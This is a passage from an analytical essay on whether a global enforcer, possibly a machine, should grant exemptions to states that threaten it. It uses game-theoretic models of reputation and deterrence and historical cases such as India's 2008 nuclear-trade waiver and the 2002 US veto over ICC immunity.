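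Exile could easily become a concession that rewards the ruler for having built the weapon. The enforcer can reduce this problem by publishing the terms in advance and offering them to anyone who disarms, whether or not he has threatened anybody. The ruler then gains nothing by making a threat. The terms would also have to be worse than what he had before he built the weapon, but better than what he can expect if he uses it.

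## What an exemption costs the rest of the order

An extorter who wins an exemption can go on doing what everyone else has given up, whereas a kidnapper who collects a ransom is still bound by the law against kidnapping. In practice, the cost of an exemption, E, grows for as long as the exemption lasts, although the earlier calculation treated it as a single number.

### Exemptions and ransoms

Suppose Russia has hidden a pathogen in forty cities and will call off the attack in return for either a payment or the right to keep its laboratories closed to inspectors. The payment is a one-time loss of 30 units. The closed laboratories add danger equivalent to a loss of 3 units a year, so the total harm equals the payment after ten years and is three times as large after thirty.

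The laboratories also let Russia build a bigger threat. If q is 0.05 and H is 1,000, an enforcer that concedes whenever qH is greater than E will give up anything worth less than 50. If Russia uses the laboratories to double the harm it could do, it can return and demand something worth nearly 100. Russia could also spend a ransom on weapons, but the enforcer would still be free to look for them.

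An exemption from the ban on conquest does the most harm to the exempted state's neighbours. Poland presumably accepted limits on its own weapons because the enforcer would protect it. Once the enforcer allows Russia to invade, Poland has a good case for rearming. If the enforcer agrees, it has granted a second exemption, and if it refuses, it is limiting Poland's ability to defend itself while Russia attacks.

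A deal about Poland would also leave the pathogen where it is, unless the enforcer insisted on its removal. If the pathogen stayed, Russia would have the exemption it asked for and, in effect, a second exemption from the ban on weapons of mass destruction.

A time limit on an exemption can reduce the damage if the enforcer can undo whatever happens before it expires. If a country is allowed to run a banned reactor for six months while it builds another power station, little harm remains at the end. But six months is long enough to annex a neighbour, and the enforcer would then have to drive the army out while facing the same hostages as before.

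An exemption without an end date continues until the principals revoke it. In the night-watchman proposal, changing the rules takes a consensus of the major powers, so a major power that held a permanent exemption could block its repeal. An exemption with an end date lapses unless the principals renew it.

A narrow exemption covers one place, weapon or purpose, and a general one lifts the whole rule for its holder. Other members will find a narrow exemption easier to accept, but it may cover more than it seems to. For example, a government that is allowed to close one laboratory to inspectors will move its worst work there.

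An enforcer may be tempted to keep an exemption secret because other members can't react to one they don't know about. It could feasibly hide an exemption that lets a member skip an inspection, though not one that allows an invasion. But if the secret gets out, the other members learn that the enforcer deceived them, and they can't tell how many other exemptions there are. If the exemption is public, they can at least see its terms and help watch the holder.

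### Rules that one exemption can defeat

The damage also depends on the rule. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared several ways individual efforts combine into something a whole community shares. Economists had usually assumed that the total is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under what he called a weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Hirshleifer wrote this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is what everyone receives.

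A ban on doomsday devices is close to a weakest-link rule. If 99 states comply and one keeps a device that could kill everybody, all 100 populations are in danger. If that device has a 1% chance of going off each year, the chance that it goes off within a century is about 63%, however well the other states behave.

A ban on conquest is closer to an additive rule, where each exemption does roughly as much damage as the last. If one state may annex one neighbour, that neighbour's people suffer terribly, but the ban still protects everyone else. Some of the harm spreads, because the conqueror gains factories, soldiers and a larger population to hold hostage, and nearby states may start to arm.

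Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a proposal for space settlement, under which every probe that leaves the solar system would carry its own enforcer. It suggests stricter monitoring for some rules than for others. The universe would survive if a few people evaded their galactic taxes, the essay argues. But some physicists think it may be possible to set off "vacuum decay", a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light, and a single settlement that set it off would doom everyone in the bubble's path.

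The rule against rival superintelligences probably belongs with the ban on doomsday devices. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes a comparison with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is useful even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got the bomb, but the draft treats even one superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange. A state with an exemption from this rule might also build something that could defeat the enforcer, and then the other rules could no longer be enforced.

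Hirshleifer found that people shirk less under a weakest-link rule than under an additive one. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. By the same logic, each state has a strong reason to obey a ban on doomsday devices as long as all the others do. An exemption weakens that reason, because a state can no longer make the world safe by complying. It still has some reason to comply, since a second device would add to the danger.

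An enforcer that has to concede something should therefore prefer to give way on an additive rule. This is little consolation to Poland, and it assumes that the other states keep complying.

### Why the others might stop complying

Even an enforcer with overwhelming force would rely on members to let inspectors in, report suspicious laboratories and host its hardware. If many of them stopped cooperating, it would have to replace their help with far more surveillance, and it would no longer be minimal.

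In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) argues that a government's trustworthiness, which includes keeping its promises, explains much of why and when people comply with its demands. Her earlier book, *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, asked why citizens pay taxes and fight in wars when shirking seems to be in their own interest. She concluded that their consent depends on whether they think both the government and their fellow citizens are behaving fairly. An exemption gives members reason to doubt both, because the enforcer has broken its promise to uphold the rule and another member is visibly not doing its part. Levi's evidence is about citizens of ordinary states, and governments may be less moved by fairness than taxpayers are, but they still care about being the only ones to disarm.

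How far defection spreads depends on how many defections each member will tolerate before defecting too. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) illustrates this with a riot, in which a person's threshold is the number of people who must already be rioting before he joins. A hothead with a threshold of zero will break a window on his own, while a cautious shopkeeper might need to see ninety others rioting first.

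The same model works for an enforcer with 100 members. One has an exemption. The other 99 have thresholds from 1 to 99, one member at each number, and member k stops complying once k members are outside the rule. If N is the number outside at one step, the number outside at the next step is:

- 1 + the number of members whose threshold is N or less

The exemption puts one member outside the rule, so member 1 leaves. Two members are then outside, so member 2 leaves, and so on until all 100 are outside.

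If the lowest threshold rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, one member is still outside the rule, but nobody follows because nobody has a threshold of 1. This small difference between two almost identical sets of members determines whether the order collapses or the exemption has no further effect. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe one of his two nearly identical crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

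The surviving order is not very safe. If the enforcer grants one more exemption, to any member, two members are outside the rule, those with a threshold of 2 leave, and everyone else eventually follows. The same happens if the enforcer grants only one exemption but the members suspect a secret second one. This can happen even if nobody makes a new threat or thinks the enforcer is weak.

### How likely is a collapse?

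The example in which everybody leaves is easy to disrupt, because it needs a member at every threshold and a gap near the bottom stops it. If each of the 99 members had a random threshold between 1 and 99, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody had a threshold of 1, so nobody would follow the exempt member out. Granovetter did a similar calculation for crowds gathering at random in a city and found that more than half would end with one rioter or none.

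More realistic thresholds can also produce sudden jumps. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were close together, almost nobody rioted. As he spread them out, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation (a measure of spread) passed about 12.2. An enforcer could therefore know its members' average threshold exactly and still not know whether it could safely grant an exemption.

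Members also pay more attention to some countries than to others. Poland would care much more about an exemption for Russia than about one for Chile. Similarly, Granovetter imagined someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined, and who counts each friend as two people. If 48 out of 100 are rioting, including 15 of his 20 friends, it looks to him like 52.5%, so he joins. Such ties can also stop a riot from spreading. When Granovetter and his colleagues simulated friendships in the crowd where everyone had rioted, the most common result was a single rioter.

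The enforcer's strength should raise members' thresholds for leaving. People join large riots partly because each person is less likely to be arrested, but there would be no such safety in numbers against a machine that could disarm fifty states as easily as one. Members that expect immediate defeat may never leave, whatever the others do. They can still delay inspections, which is harder to punish. Strength deters less if the exemption was won by a threat, since members have just seen a way around it.

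Thresholds are hard to measure before people act on them. Granovetter suggested working them out afterwards, from the order in which people joined, and using the results to predict what similar groups would do. David Dozier tried this with the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. He estimated thresholds from 18 villages and made predictions for the other five. The predictions were very good when his equations explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse than predictions from ordinary methods when the equations explained less. Granovetter advised caution about the good results, because Dozier could not have measured some of the variables in advance. With a global enforcer, there would be no similar groups from which to estimate thresholds.

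The enforcer could guess fairly well which states would leave first, since the exempt state's neighbours have the most to fear. Giving them extra protection before announcing an exemption might prevent a chain of departures.

### India's exemption from nuclear trade rules

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 countries that coordinated their nuclear exports, exempted India from one of its main rules. The group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, with which India broke promises to use Canadian and American imports only for peaceful purposes. Since 1992 the rule had barred most nuclear trade with countries that kept part of their nuclear programme closed to international inspectors, except the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. India had nuclear weapons, but it had never signed the treaty and had tested too late to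 count as one of the five.

The United States campaigned for the waiver for three years, as the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* recounts; India did not extort it. South Asian Voices' *Ten Years of the Indo-U.S. Civilian Nuclear Agreement* argues that both governments really wanted a partnership to counterbalance China. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest against the American pressure. One diplomat told Reuters that the final decision met with "complete silence". Because nobody had threatened the group, the case gives some idea of the harm an exemption does apart from the harm of being seen to give in to a threat.

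The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India was public and fairly narrow, and it had no end date. Members could sell India nuclear equipment and material only for civilian facilities under international inspection, and had to tell each other about approved sales. The members based the waiver on several Indian promises, including a continued halt to nuclear testing, and New Zealand declared that a test would make it void. But nothing in the text ended trade automatically. The group works by consensus, so any single member could have blocked the waiver, and any single member could later stop the others from cutting India off.

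In answers to a congressional committee's questions about the deal, the Bush administration said that promises of fuel supplies would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. It asked the committee not to publish the answers, but the chairman released them four days before the group's decision, and the Indian opposition accused its government of misleading the country.

Critics expected the waiver for India to do serious damage. Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". He argued that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan would respond by building more bombs. The Japan Times' *Worrisome NSG agreement* (2008) predicted that Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and others would ask for the same treatment. Before the decision, the Arms Control Association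 had warned that China might seek an exemption for Pakistan, and said the American proposal had already encouraged Russia to ignore the rules and supply fuel to two Indian reactors.

By 2017 the group had 48 members and still worked by consensus, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). No country left the NPT in the decade after the waiver, and neither North Korea nor Iran got a waiver.

The prediction about Pakistan was more accurate. China later built more reactors there without asking for an exemption, saying that an agreement from before it joined the group covered them. But it had been supplying Pakistan for years and might well have built them without the waiver. India's and Pakistan's arsenals also grew. Outside estimates in 2008 gave each country well under 100 warheads, and Business Today's *India expands nuclear edge over Pakistan; China races ahead in warhead buildup* (2026)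 reports current estimates of 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. Both were already building weapons before 2008, so it is hard to tell how much the waiver added.

Several things may explain why the damage was limited. India already had nuclear weapons, so the waiver did not create a new nuclear power. The rule was closer to additive than to weakest-link, since selling reactors to one more country does not make every other export control useless. Most members of the NPT also have their own reasons not to build a bomb, whatever India is allowed to buy, so their thresholds, in Granovetter's terms, were high. An exemption that let one state build a doomsday device, or a second waiver for Pakistan, would be a much harder test.

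Other countries mostly reacted by bargaining. The waiver encouraged India to apply for full membership of the group, and Pakistan also applied. According to *The NSG after Seoul*, by the former Pakistani ambassador Akram (2016), China and 11 other countries turned the discussion at the group's 2016 meeting in Seoul to general criteria for admitting any nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, and the members never considered India's bid. India was still seeking membership in June 2026. If it joins, it will be able to block Pakistan's application and any attempt to end its own waiver.

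## Whether one concession invites further demands

India got its waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group by lobbying, so it didn't show other governments how the group would respond to a threat. If Russia won an exemption with a hidden pathogen, other governments would learn that threats work. Some might then hide pathogens of their own, in which case the exemption would do far more harm than it did to Poland alone.

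The usual argument for refusing has four steps:

1. Many agents could threaten the enforcer, and they can see how it treats one another.
2. They don't know whether it ever gives in.
3. A concession shows them that it does.
4. Those who were holding back out of doubt then make demands of their own.

In the earlier example, the enforcer expected to lose 50 by refusing and 30 by conceding, so it should have conceded. Suppose that a refusal would deter a second extorter with an identical threat, while a concession would encourage him. The enforcer would then lose 60 by conceding twice and 50 by refusing once. If the second extorter might not appear after a concession, refusing is better as long as his chance of appearing is above two-thirds.

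### Why a logical enforcer might always give in

The German economist Reinhard Selten found a problem with this argument in the 1970s, using an example that Trockel (1986) details in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 in a town if the rival stays out, 2 if it tolerates the rival, and 0 if it starts a price war. The rival gets 1 by staying out, 2 if the chain tolerates him, and 0 in a price war. Everyone can see what happened in the earlier towns.

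In the last town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will tolerate the rival, who knows this and opens his shop. A price war in the nineteenth town cannot change what will happen in the twentieth, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier town, so the chain tolerates all 20 rivals and earns 40. Yet it seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few rivals in order to scare off the rest. If it frightened off just nine, it would earn more than 40, even if it earned nothing in the other towns.

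In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called the gap between this logic and plausible behaviour "disturbing". He thought explaining what people really do would require a theory of limited rationality.

An enforcer facing 20 possible extorters is in a similar position. Making a threat is like opening a shop, conceding is like tolerating the rival, and refusing is like starting a price war. If everyone knows that the enforcer would rather concede than bear the risk of refusing, all 20 will make threats and get exemptions. The comparison leaves out the extorter's choice of whether to carry out the threat if the enforcer refuses. It also assumes that everyone knows which extorter is the last, which is unlikely in practice.

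Trockel thought that rivals might reasonably give more weight to what they had seen than to the logic. Suppose the first seven rivals trust the logic and open shops, and the chain fights all seven. The eighth must decide whether to believe that the chain will now stop. If he and the next eight stay out, the chain has earned 45, so its price wars were worth the cost and his fear was justified. Trockel formalized this as a game in which the chain chooses its response before it knows whether the rival will enter. In this game, deterrence can work even though nobody doubts that the chain is rational. The first seven rivals would also do better to stay out if they foresaw this. If they didn't, an enforcer would have to refuse seven real threats to show that it would keep refusing, and it might lose several cities.

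### How a small doubt can deter most extorters

Selten's result depends on everyone being certain about the chain's preferences. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that even slight doubt can reverse it. In their version, the defender is probably an ordinary one that would rather concede than fight, but with a small probability δ it is a stubborn one that would rather fight even if nobody else were watching.

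Applied to the enforcer, the payoffs from each threat are as follows, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1:

| What happens | Extorter gets | Ordinary enforcer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The extorter makes no threat | 0 | a |
| He makes a threat and the enforcer concedes | b | 0 |
| He makes a threat and the enforcer refuses | b − 1 | −1 |

Let p be an extorter's current estimate of the probability that the enforcer is stubborn. It starts at δ. The last extorter knows that an ordinary enforcer will concede to him, because there are no later extorters to deter. The enforcer will refuse him only if it is stubborn, so a threat is worth b − p to him, and he should make it if p is less than b.

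The second-to-last extorter has to consider that an ordinary enforcer might refuse him in order to look stubborn. Kreps and Wilson found that if p is below b, an ordinary enforcer will refuse just often enough that a refusal raises the last extorter's estimate to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the overall probability of a refusal is then p/b. A threat is worth making only if this is less than b, which means that p has to be less than b². The same steps give b³ for the extorter before him, and so on. The general rule is:

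- with n extorters left, the next one makes no threat if p is greater than bⁿ

Since b is less than 1, bⁿ is very small when many extorters are left. A single concession reduces p to zero, because a stubborn enforcer would never have conceded. Every remaining extorter then makes a demand and gets what he wants.

Kreps and Wilson use the example of δ = 1/10 and b = 1/2. With 20 extorters, numbered so that 20 goes first and 1 goes last, the outcome is:

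| Extorters left | Value p must exceed to deter the next one | Actual value of p | What the next one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | Makes no threat |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | Makes no threat |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.1 | Makes no threat |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | Makes no threat |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | Makes a threat |

A one-in-ten chance that the enforcer is stubborn deters 17 of the 20 extorters. Deterrence starts to weaken at number 4. Until then, even an ordinary enforcer would be certain to refuse. With n extorters left and p below bⁿ⁻¹, it refuses with probability:

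- (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹)

An ordinary enforcer would refuse number 4 about 78% of the time. The chance that the enforcer is stubborn raises the overall chance of a refusal to 80%. Number 4 needs it to be below 50%, so he still makes no threat. An ordinary enforcer would refuse number 3 only a third of the time, and the overall chance of a refusal is 40%, so number 3 makes his threat.

If the enforcer gives in to number 3, it will have to give in to the last two as well. If it refuses, p rises to 0.25, and number 2 is then indifferent between making a threat and staying quiet.

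An ordinary enforcer can expect to gain 17a from its reputation, but would gain nothing if everyone knew it was ordinary. Suppose extorter 20 makes a threat by mistake. If the enforcer conceded, it would avoid a loss of 1 but forgo the 16a (32 if a is 2) that it would otherwise gain from extorters 19 to 4.

Even if the initial chance of stubbornness is only one in a thousand, extorters still make no demands as long as at least ten are left. Adding more extorters also doesn't hurt the enforcer in this model. With 100 of them and δ = 1/10, the enforcer would still have trouble only with the last three, and it would have even more reason to refuse the others. So a large audience can help an enforcer that hasn't yet conceded anything, although it makes the first concession much more damaging.

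### Extorters with little to lose

The value of b depends on how much an extorter could gain from a threat compared with how much he would lose if it failed. At b = 1/2, the gain and the loss are equal. The table shows the results of Kreps and Wilson's rule for other values of b, still with 20 extorters and a one-in-ten chance that the enforcer is stubborn.

| Possible gain compared with possible loss | b | Extorters who keep quiet before the first threat |
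|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 0.2 | 19 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 17 |
| Four times as large | 0.8 | 10 |
| Nine times as large | 0.9 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the first extorter makes a threat. A reputation for refusing therefore does little good if extorters lose almost nothing when a threat fails. The enforcer also has to punish failed threats heavily, for example by removing the government responsible. The offer of safe exile described earlier works against this, because it reduces what a ruler loses when a threat fails.

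### What the enforcer's reputation depends on

The economist Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that each extorter could know the enforcer is an ordinary one, as long as he suspects that the others might not know. The enforcer then has a reason to refuse him in order to impress the others, so the extorter makes no demand.

This breaks down only if the enforcer's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Kreps and Wilson considered this a very strong assumption for real life, but it might hold for a machine with a published mandate. If anyone can read that the machine will concede whenever it expects refusing to cause more harm than conceding, it cannot bluff, and Selten's argument applies again. A reputation is more useful to an enforcer whose instructions are vague, or whose human principals might overrule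 it.

The enforcer also has to care enough about the future. An ordinary enforcer gives in to the first threat if it values each round less than 1/(a + 1) times as much as the one before. If a is 2, it gives in when next year matters to it less than a third as much as this year. A machine could presumably be more patient than that, but a president facing an epidemic a month before an election might not be.

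Kreps and Wilson admitted that they had "loaded the deck" by making a reputation so easy to destroy, since this is what makes it worth defending. In practice, a concession might not prove that the enforcer would give in again. If it gave in because of a software fault that its principals then fixed, other extorters might reasonably keep most of their doubts. Kreps and Wilson also suspected that a theorist could get almost any result out of this kind of game by choosing the right small initial doubt. They worked with a defender that might enjoy fighting, but extorters would behave differently if they suspected that the enforcer was more lenient toward governments with real grievances.

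### When the extorter has a reputation too

An extorter who expects to make several demands has his own reason to look stubborn. Kreps and Wilson analysed a second game, in which one challenger faces the same defender repeatedly and each thinks the other might prefer a fight. This becomes a game of chicken, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up, and whoever gives up first reveals that it was bluffing.

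The outcome depends largely on which side starts with the more frightening reputation. Suppose a is 2, b is 1/2, and the extorter thinks there is a 10% chance that the enforcer is stubborn. In the continuous-time version of the game, the enforcer has the advantage if it puts the chance of facing a fanatic below about 32% (the square root of 0.1). If it puts that chance at 10%, the extorter makes no threat about 68% of the time. If it puts the chance at 50%, the extorter always makes a threat, and the enforcer gives in immediately 60% of the time.

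An extorter can benefit from seeming fanatical, just as the enforcer can benefit from seeming inflexible. If neither gives in at the start, they can keep hurting each other for a long time, even if both are bluffing.

### When refusing makes the enforcer weaker

Machiavelli warned that a ruler who gives in to a threat will face further demands. But he limited this to a ruler with one enemy, and thought a ruler with several would be wiser to give one of them some of his possessions. *Rational Appeasement* (2004), by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, develops this second idea into an objection to Kreps and Wilson, who assume that a defender can fight as often as it likes. If each fight uses up troops or money, refusing the first challenger may encourage the second.

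Treisman's model has a central ruler and two regions that decide in turn whether to defy him. The following numbers fit it:

- Each region owes a tax of 15.
- A fight costs each side 10.
- A strong ruler collects the tax if he fights, while a weak one collects nothing.
- Both regions think there is a 75% chance that the ruler is strong.
- Even a strong ruler can collect only half as much in a second fight.

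Suppose the first region refuses to pay and a strong ruler fights. He collects 15 at a cost of 10, leaving him with 5. A second fight would bring in 7.5 and cost 10, so he won't fight again. The second region knows this and doesn't pay, so his total stays at 5.

If the ruler concedes to the first region, he faces the second at full strength. The second region has a 75% chance of losing 25 if it refuses, an expected loss of 18.75, so it prefers to pay the 15. The ruler gets 15 instead of 5. Because even a strong ruler would concede to the first region, the second can't infer from the concession that he is weak. If fighting didn't weaken him, he would do better to fight the first region and collect from the second, for a total of 20.

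Treisman thinks Britain followed this strategy successfully at the end of the nineteenth century. It backed down to the United States over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, then over a Central American canal, and then over the border of Alaska. The *Saturday Review* complained that "perpetual surrender only means further demands". But Britain needed its forces elsewhere. The Boer War tied up 300,000 troops at its height, and the French and Russian navies together were almost as large as Britain's. When a French expedition confronted the British at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, less than three years after the concession over Venezuela, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

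The British case supports Treisman's claim that other countries don't automatically take advantage of a concession. But the United States, which received the concession, made two more demands within about seven years. Treisman cites a historical study that found no evidence that one concession led to harsher American demands, and the three disputes had separate causes.

Habsburg Spain, by contrast, fought to protect its reputation. Its chief minister, the Duke of Lerma, had made peace with England in 1604 and agreed a truce with the Dutch rebels in 1609, but his successors cared much more about prestige. One official wrote in 1625 that "the lack of money is serious, but it is more important to preserve reputation". Spain sent troops to Bohemia and then intervened in a succession dispute in Italy. The Dutch still refused to extend the truce when it ran out in 1621. Treisman points out that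 these interventions should have frightened them if fighting builds a useful reputation. Spanish funding for the war in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in the next five years, partly because the Italian campaigns were expensive. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and took part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640, Spain was also facing revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

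Treisman uses these two cases to illustrate his model, not to test it. Spain also suffered from plague, drought and economic depression, so it might have declined even under a more cautious minister.

A global enforcer may have less to worry about than Philip IV did. If it can disarm fifty states as easily as one, a fight hardly weakens it. But an enforcer that is searching forty cities for one pathogen may have no capacity left to search for a second. It can reduce this problem by building more search capacity than a single crisis requires. The governments behind the enforcer could also become less willing to refuse demands. If an extorter killed a million people after one refusal, they might not accept another refusal, and the next extorter would know it.

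Treisman also suggests that an appeaser can keep different reputations for different kinds of conflict. If the United States gave in to a nuclear-armed North Korea, he argues, other countries could infer little about how it would treat those without nuclear weapons, because even a very determined government might yield to a nuclear threat. By this reasoning, a concession to an extorter with a doomsday device wouldn't encourage someone who can only threaten a power grid, though it would give that person a reason to build a doomsday device.

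### Concessions that nobody sees clearly

Kreps and Wilson assume that everyone can see whether the defender fought or gave in. With a global enforcer this would often be unclear. An inspection might be late because the inspectors were busy, or because a government threatened to poison a reservoir.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that a player whose actions are seen only imperfectly can't forever keep up a reputation for doing something it wouldn't do if everyone knew its real preferences. An ordinary enforcer's refusals are an example of such behaviour. The intuition is that once people are almost sure an enforcer never yields, one suspicious incident barely changes their minds, so an ordinary enforcer is tempted to make a quiet concession now and then. Over time the incidents add up, and people work out what kind of enforcer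 they are dealing with.

If each secret concession has a 10% chance of coming to light, the enforcer will probably keep the first one hidden. But the chance of keeping ten hidden is only about 35%.

The theorem concerns the very long run, so a bluff might still last as long as anyone needs it to. It also doesn't apply to an enforcer that would refuse even if everyone understood its preferences. But an innocent delay by such an enforcer can still look like a concession. The enforcer could publish the reasons for each delay and let outsiders check them, although some reasons might reveal to an extorter where it is searching.

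### Threats that would leave no future

An enforcer must survive to benefit from its reputation. Kreps and Wilson's defender refuses extorter 20 because later extorters, numbered 19 to 4, will then stay quiet. If extorter 20 sets off a doomsday device, neither the enforcer nor the later extorters will survive, so refusing helps the enforcer's reputation only if the extorter backs down.

Suppose that conceding removes the immediate danger but invites later demands with an expected loss of F. If E is the loss from the exemption itself, the expected loss from conceding is E + F. The expected loss from refusing is r × H, where r is the probability that the extorter carries out the threat after a refusal and H is the loss if that happens. If H is the loss of everything the enforcer protects, E + F can't be larger than H, so refusing is never better than conceding when r is 1, however many extorters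 are waiting. But when r is 5% and H is 1,000, the expected loss from refusing is 50, so if E is 30, refusing is better when F is more than 20. The reputation argument can therefore still favor refusing a total threat, as long as the extorter is probably bluffing.

The later demands could also come with doomsday devices. Suppose the enforcer concedes to 20 extorters in turn, and each keeps a device with a 1% chance of going off by accident. The chance that at least one goes off is about 18%. If refusing the first extorter carried a 5% risk but deterred the other 19, the enforcer would be safer refusing.

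But it isn't clear that refusing would deter the other 19, who would know that the enforcer has to decide afresh each time whether to risk everything. Refusing to give in to lesser threats would give them even less information, since an enforcer that lets a government black out a city might still give in to save humanity.

At the other extreme, Treisman notes that giving in is never rational if a challenger intends to destroy its opponent in a single round whatever happens.

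### Do real leaders pay attention to past concessions?

Thomas Schelling thought that one concession invited further demands, at least in the Cold War. He wrote that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead in Korea to save face, and that this was "undoubtedly worth it", because Soviet expectations about American behaviour were so valuable. Several political scientists later looked for evidence and concluded that he was wrong. *Selling Schelling Short*, an article partly in his defence, describes their work.

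Daryl Press compared the theory that leaders judge a threat's credibility by whether the other side has kept its word in the past with the theory that they look only at its current power and interests. He examined the crises over Munich in 1938–39, Berlin in 1958–61 and Cuba in 1962, and found that leaders hardly ever referred to an opponent's past behaviour when they assessed its threats. Munich is the standard example of a concession that led to further demands.

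Jonathan Mercer's explanation is that a reputation forms only when people attribute behaviour to character rather than circumstances. He argued that when an enemy backs down, observers tend to credit the situation, so they don't expect the enemy to back down next time. If extorters think this way, they might attribute Russia's exemption to an unusually frightening pathogen and not to the enforcer's weakness. Paul Huth's survey of deterrence research also found only weak support for the idea that the credibility of each of a state's commitments depends on whether it keeps the others.

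These findings figured in the 2013 debate over whether to strike Syria. President Obama had warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and the Syrian military then killed about 1,400 people with sarin. Commentators who opposed air strikes cited Press, Mercer and Ted Hopf, another critic of Schelling, to argue that failing to act on the warning wouldn't damage American credibility. The United States threatened to strike, and Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons. The episode is weak evidence about reputation, because nobody can observe what later opponents would have done if Obama had dropped the matter.

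Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), reject the critics' conclusion. They object, among other things, that past behaviour can affect what people believe about a country's interests. A leader who says that the enforcer doesn't care much about Poland may believe this because the enforcer did nothing the last time someone threatened Poland. A researcher who classifies his remark as one about interests will miss reputation's role in it.

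They also think the critics look for reputation in a biased way. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a historian who studied only the extorters who made threats would miss the 17 who kept quiet because of the enforcer's reputation. The historian might conclude that reputation hardly matters, because it failed to stop the extorters who made threats. A better test is to ask which countries face challenges in the first place. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did this with statistics on disputes between states and found that past behaviour helps predict who gets challenged.

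War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a reply to critics, accepts that a state's record probably has some influence on its adversaries, but denies that the United States has to intervene in one country to coerce another. *Selling Schelling Short* argues that reputation matters most when the same two opponents expect to meet again, or when a new crisis closely resembles an old one. Schelling himself wrote that saving face doesn't justify every sacrifice.

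Even this moderate view suggests that governments would remember an enforcer's concessions, because it would deal with the same governments for as long as it existed. The closest evidence comes from governments that face several separatist groups. A central government is usually much stronger than any one group, and the others watch how it responds. Barbara Walter, an American political scientist, found that governments were less willing to make concessions to one group when the country contained more groups that might follow. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, which summarises research on the subject, reports that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than governments that hold firm.

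This doesn't prove that the concessions caused the later challenges. A government may give in because its army is weak, and a weak army would attract other rebels anyway. An enforcer with overwhelming force wouldn't have that problem. But the separatists are like the extorters in the ways that matter most for reputation, since they all deal with the same authority and often want much the same thing. An enforcer that gives one state an exemption should therefore expect the next demand to come from a state that wants a similar exemption and can make a similar threat.

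## Cases in which enforcers were threatened for exemptions

No global enforcer has ever existed, but states and criminal groups have obtained exemptions from weaker authorities by threatening them. The United States did this to the UN Security Council in 2002, Colombian drug traffickers to their own government in the years up to 1991, North Korea to nuclear inspectors and the countries behind them in 1993–94, and gunmen in Culiacán, Mexico, to the army in a single afternoon in 2019.

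### American peacekeepers and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when their own countries are unwilling or unable to. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect on 1 July 2002. The United States hadn't joined, but the Court can also try citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory, and American peacekeepers served in several member countries.

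In May 2002 the United States announced that it would oppose the renewal of every UN peacekeeping mandate unless the Security Council gave its peacekeepers immunity, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Compilation of documents on SC Res 1422/1487* (2016). On 30 June, hours before the Rome Statute took effect, the United States vetoed a resolution to extend the UN mission that supervised the police in Bosnia. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for the extension and Bulgaria abstained. According to the United Nations (2002) record of the meeting, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that the veto was not directed at the people of Bosnia and that failing to protect peacekeepers "could only end in damage to international peacekeeping generally".

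The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, replied that the United States could simply have withdrawn its 46 police officers from Bosnia. That would have been hard bargaining at most, since nobody else had a right to American police. Shutting down the whole mission went further, because the United States had supported it for years and had no other reason to end it. Levitte also pointed out that another international tribunal already had jurisdiction over Bosnia and had never caused the Americans any trouble. The veto therefore makes much more sense as extortion, with the Bosnians as hostages, than as a way to protect the 46 officers.

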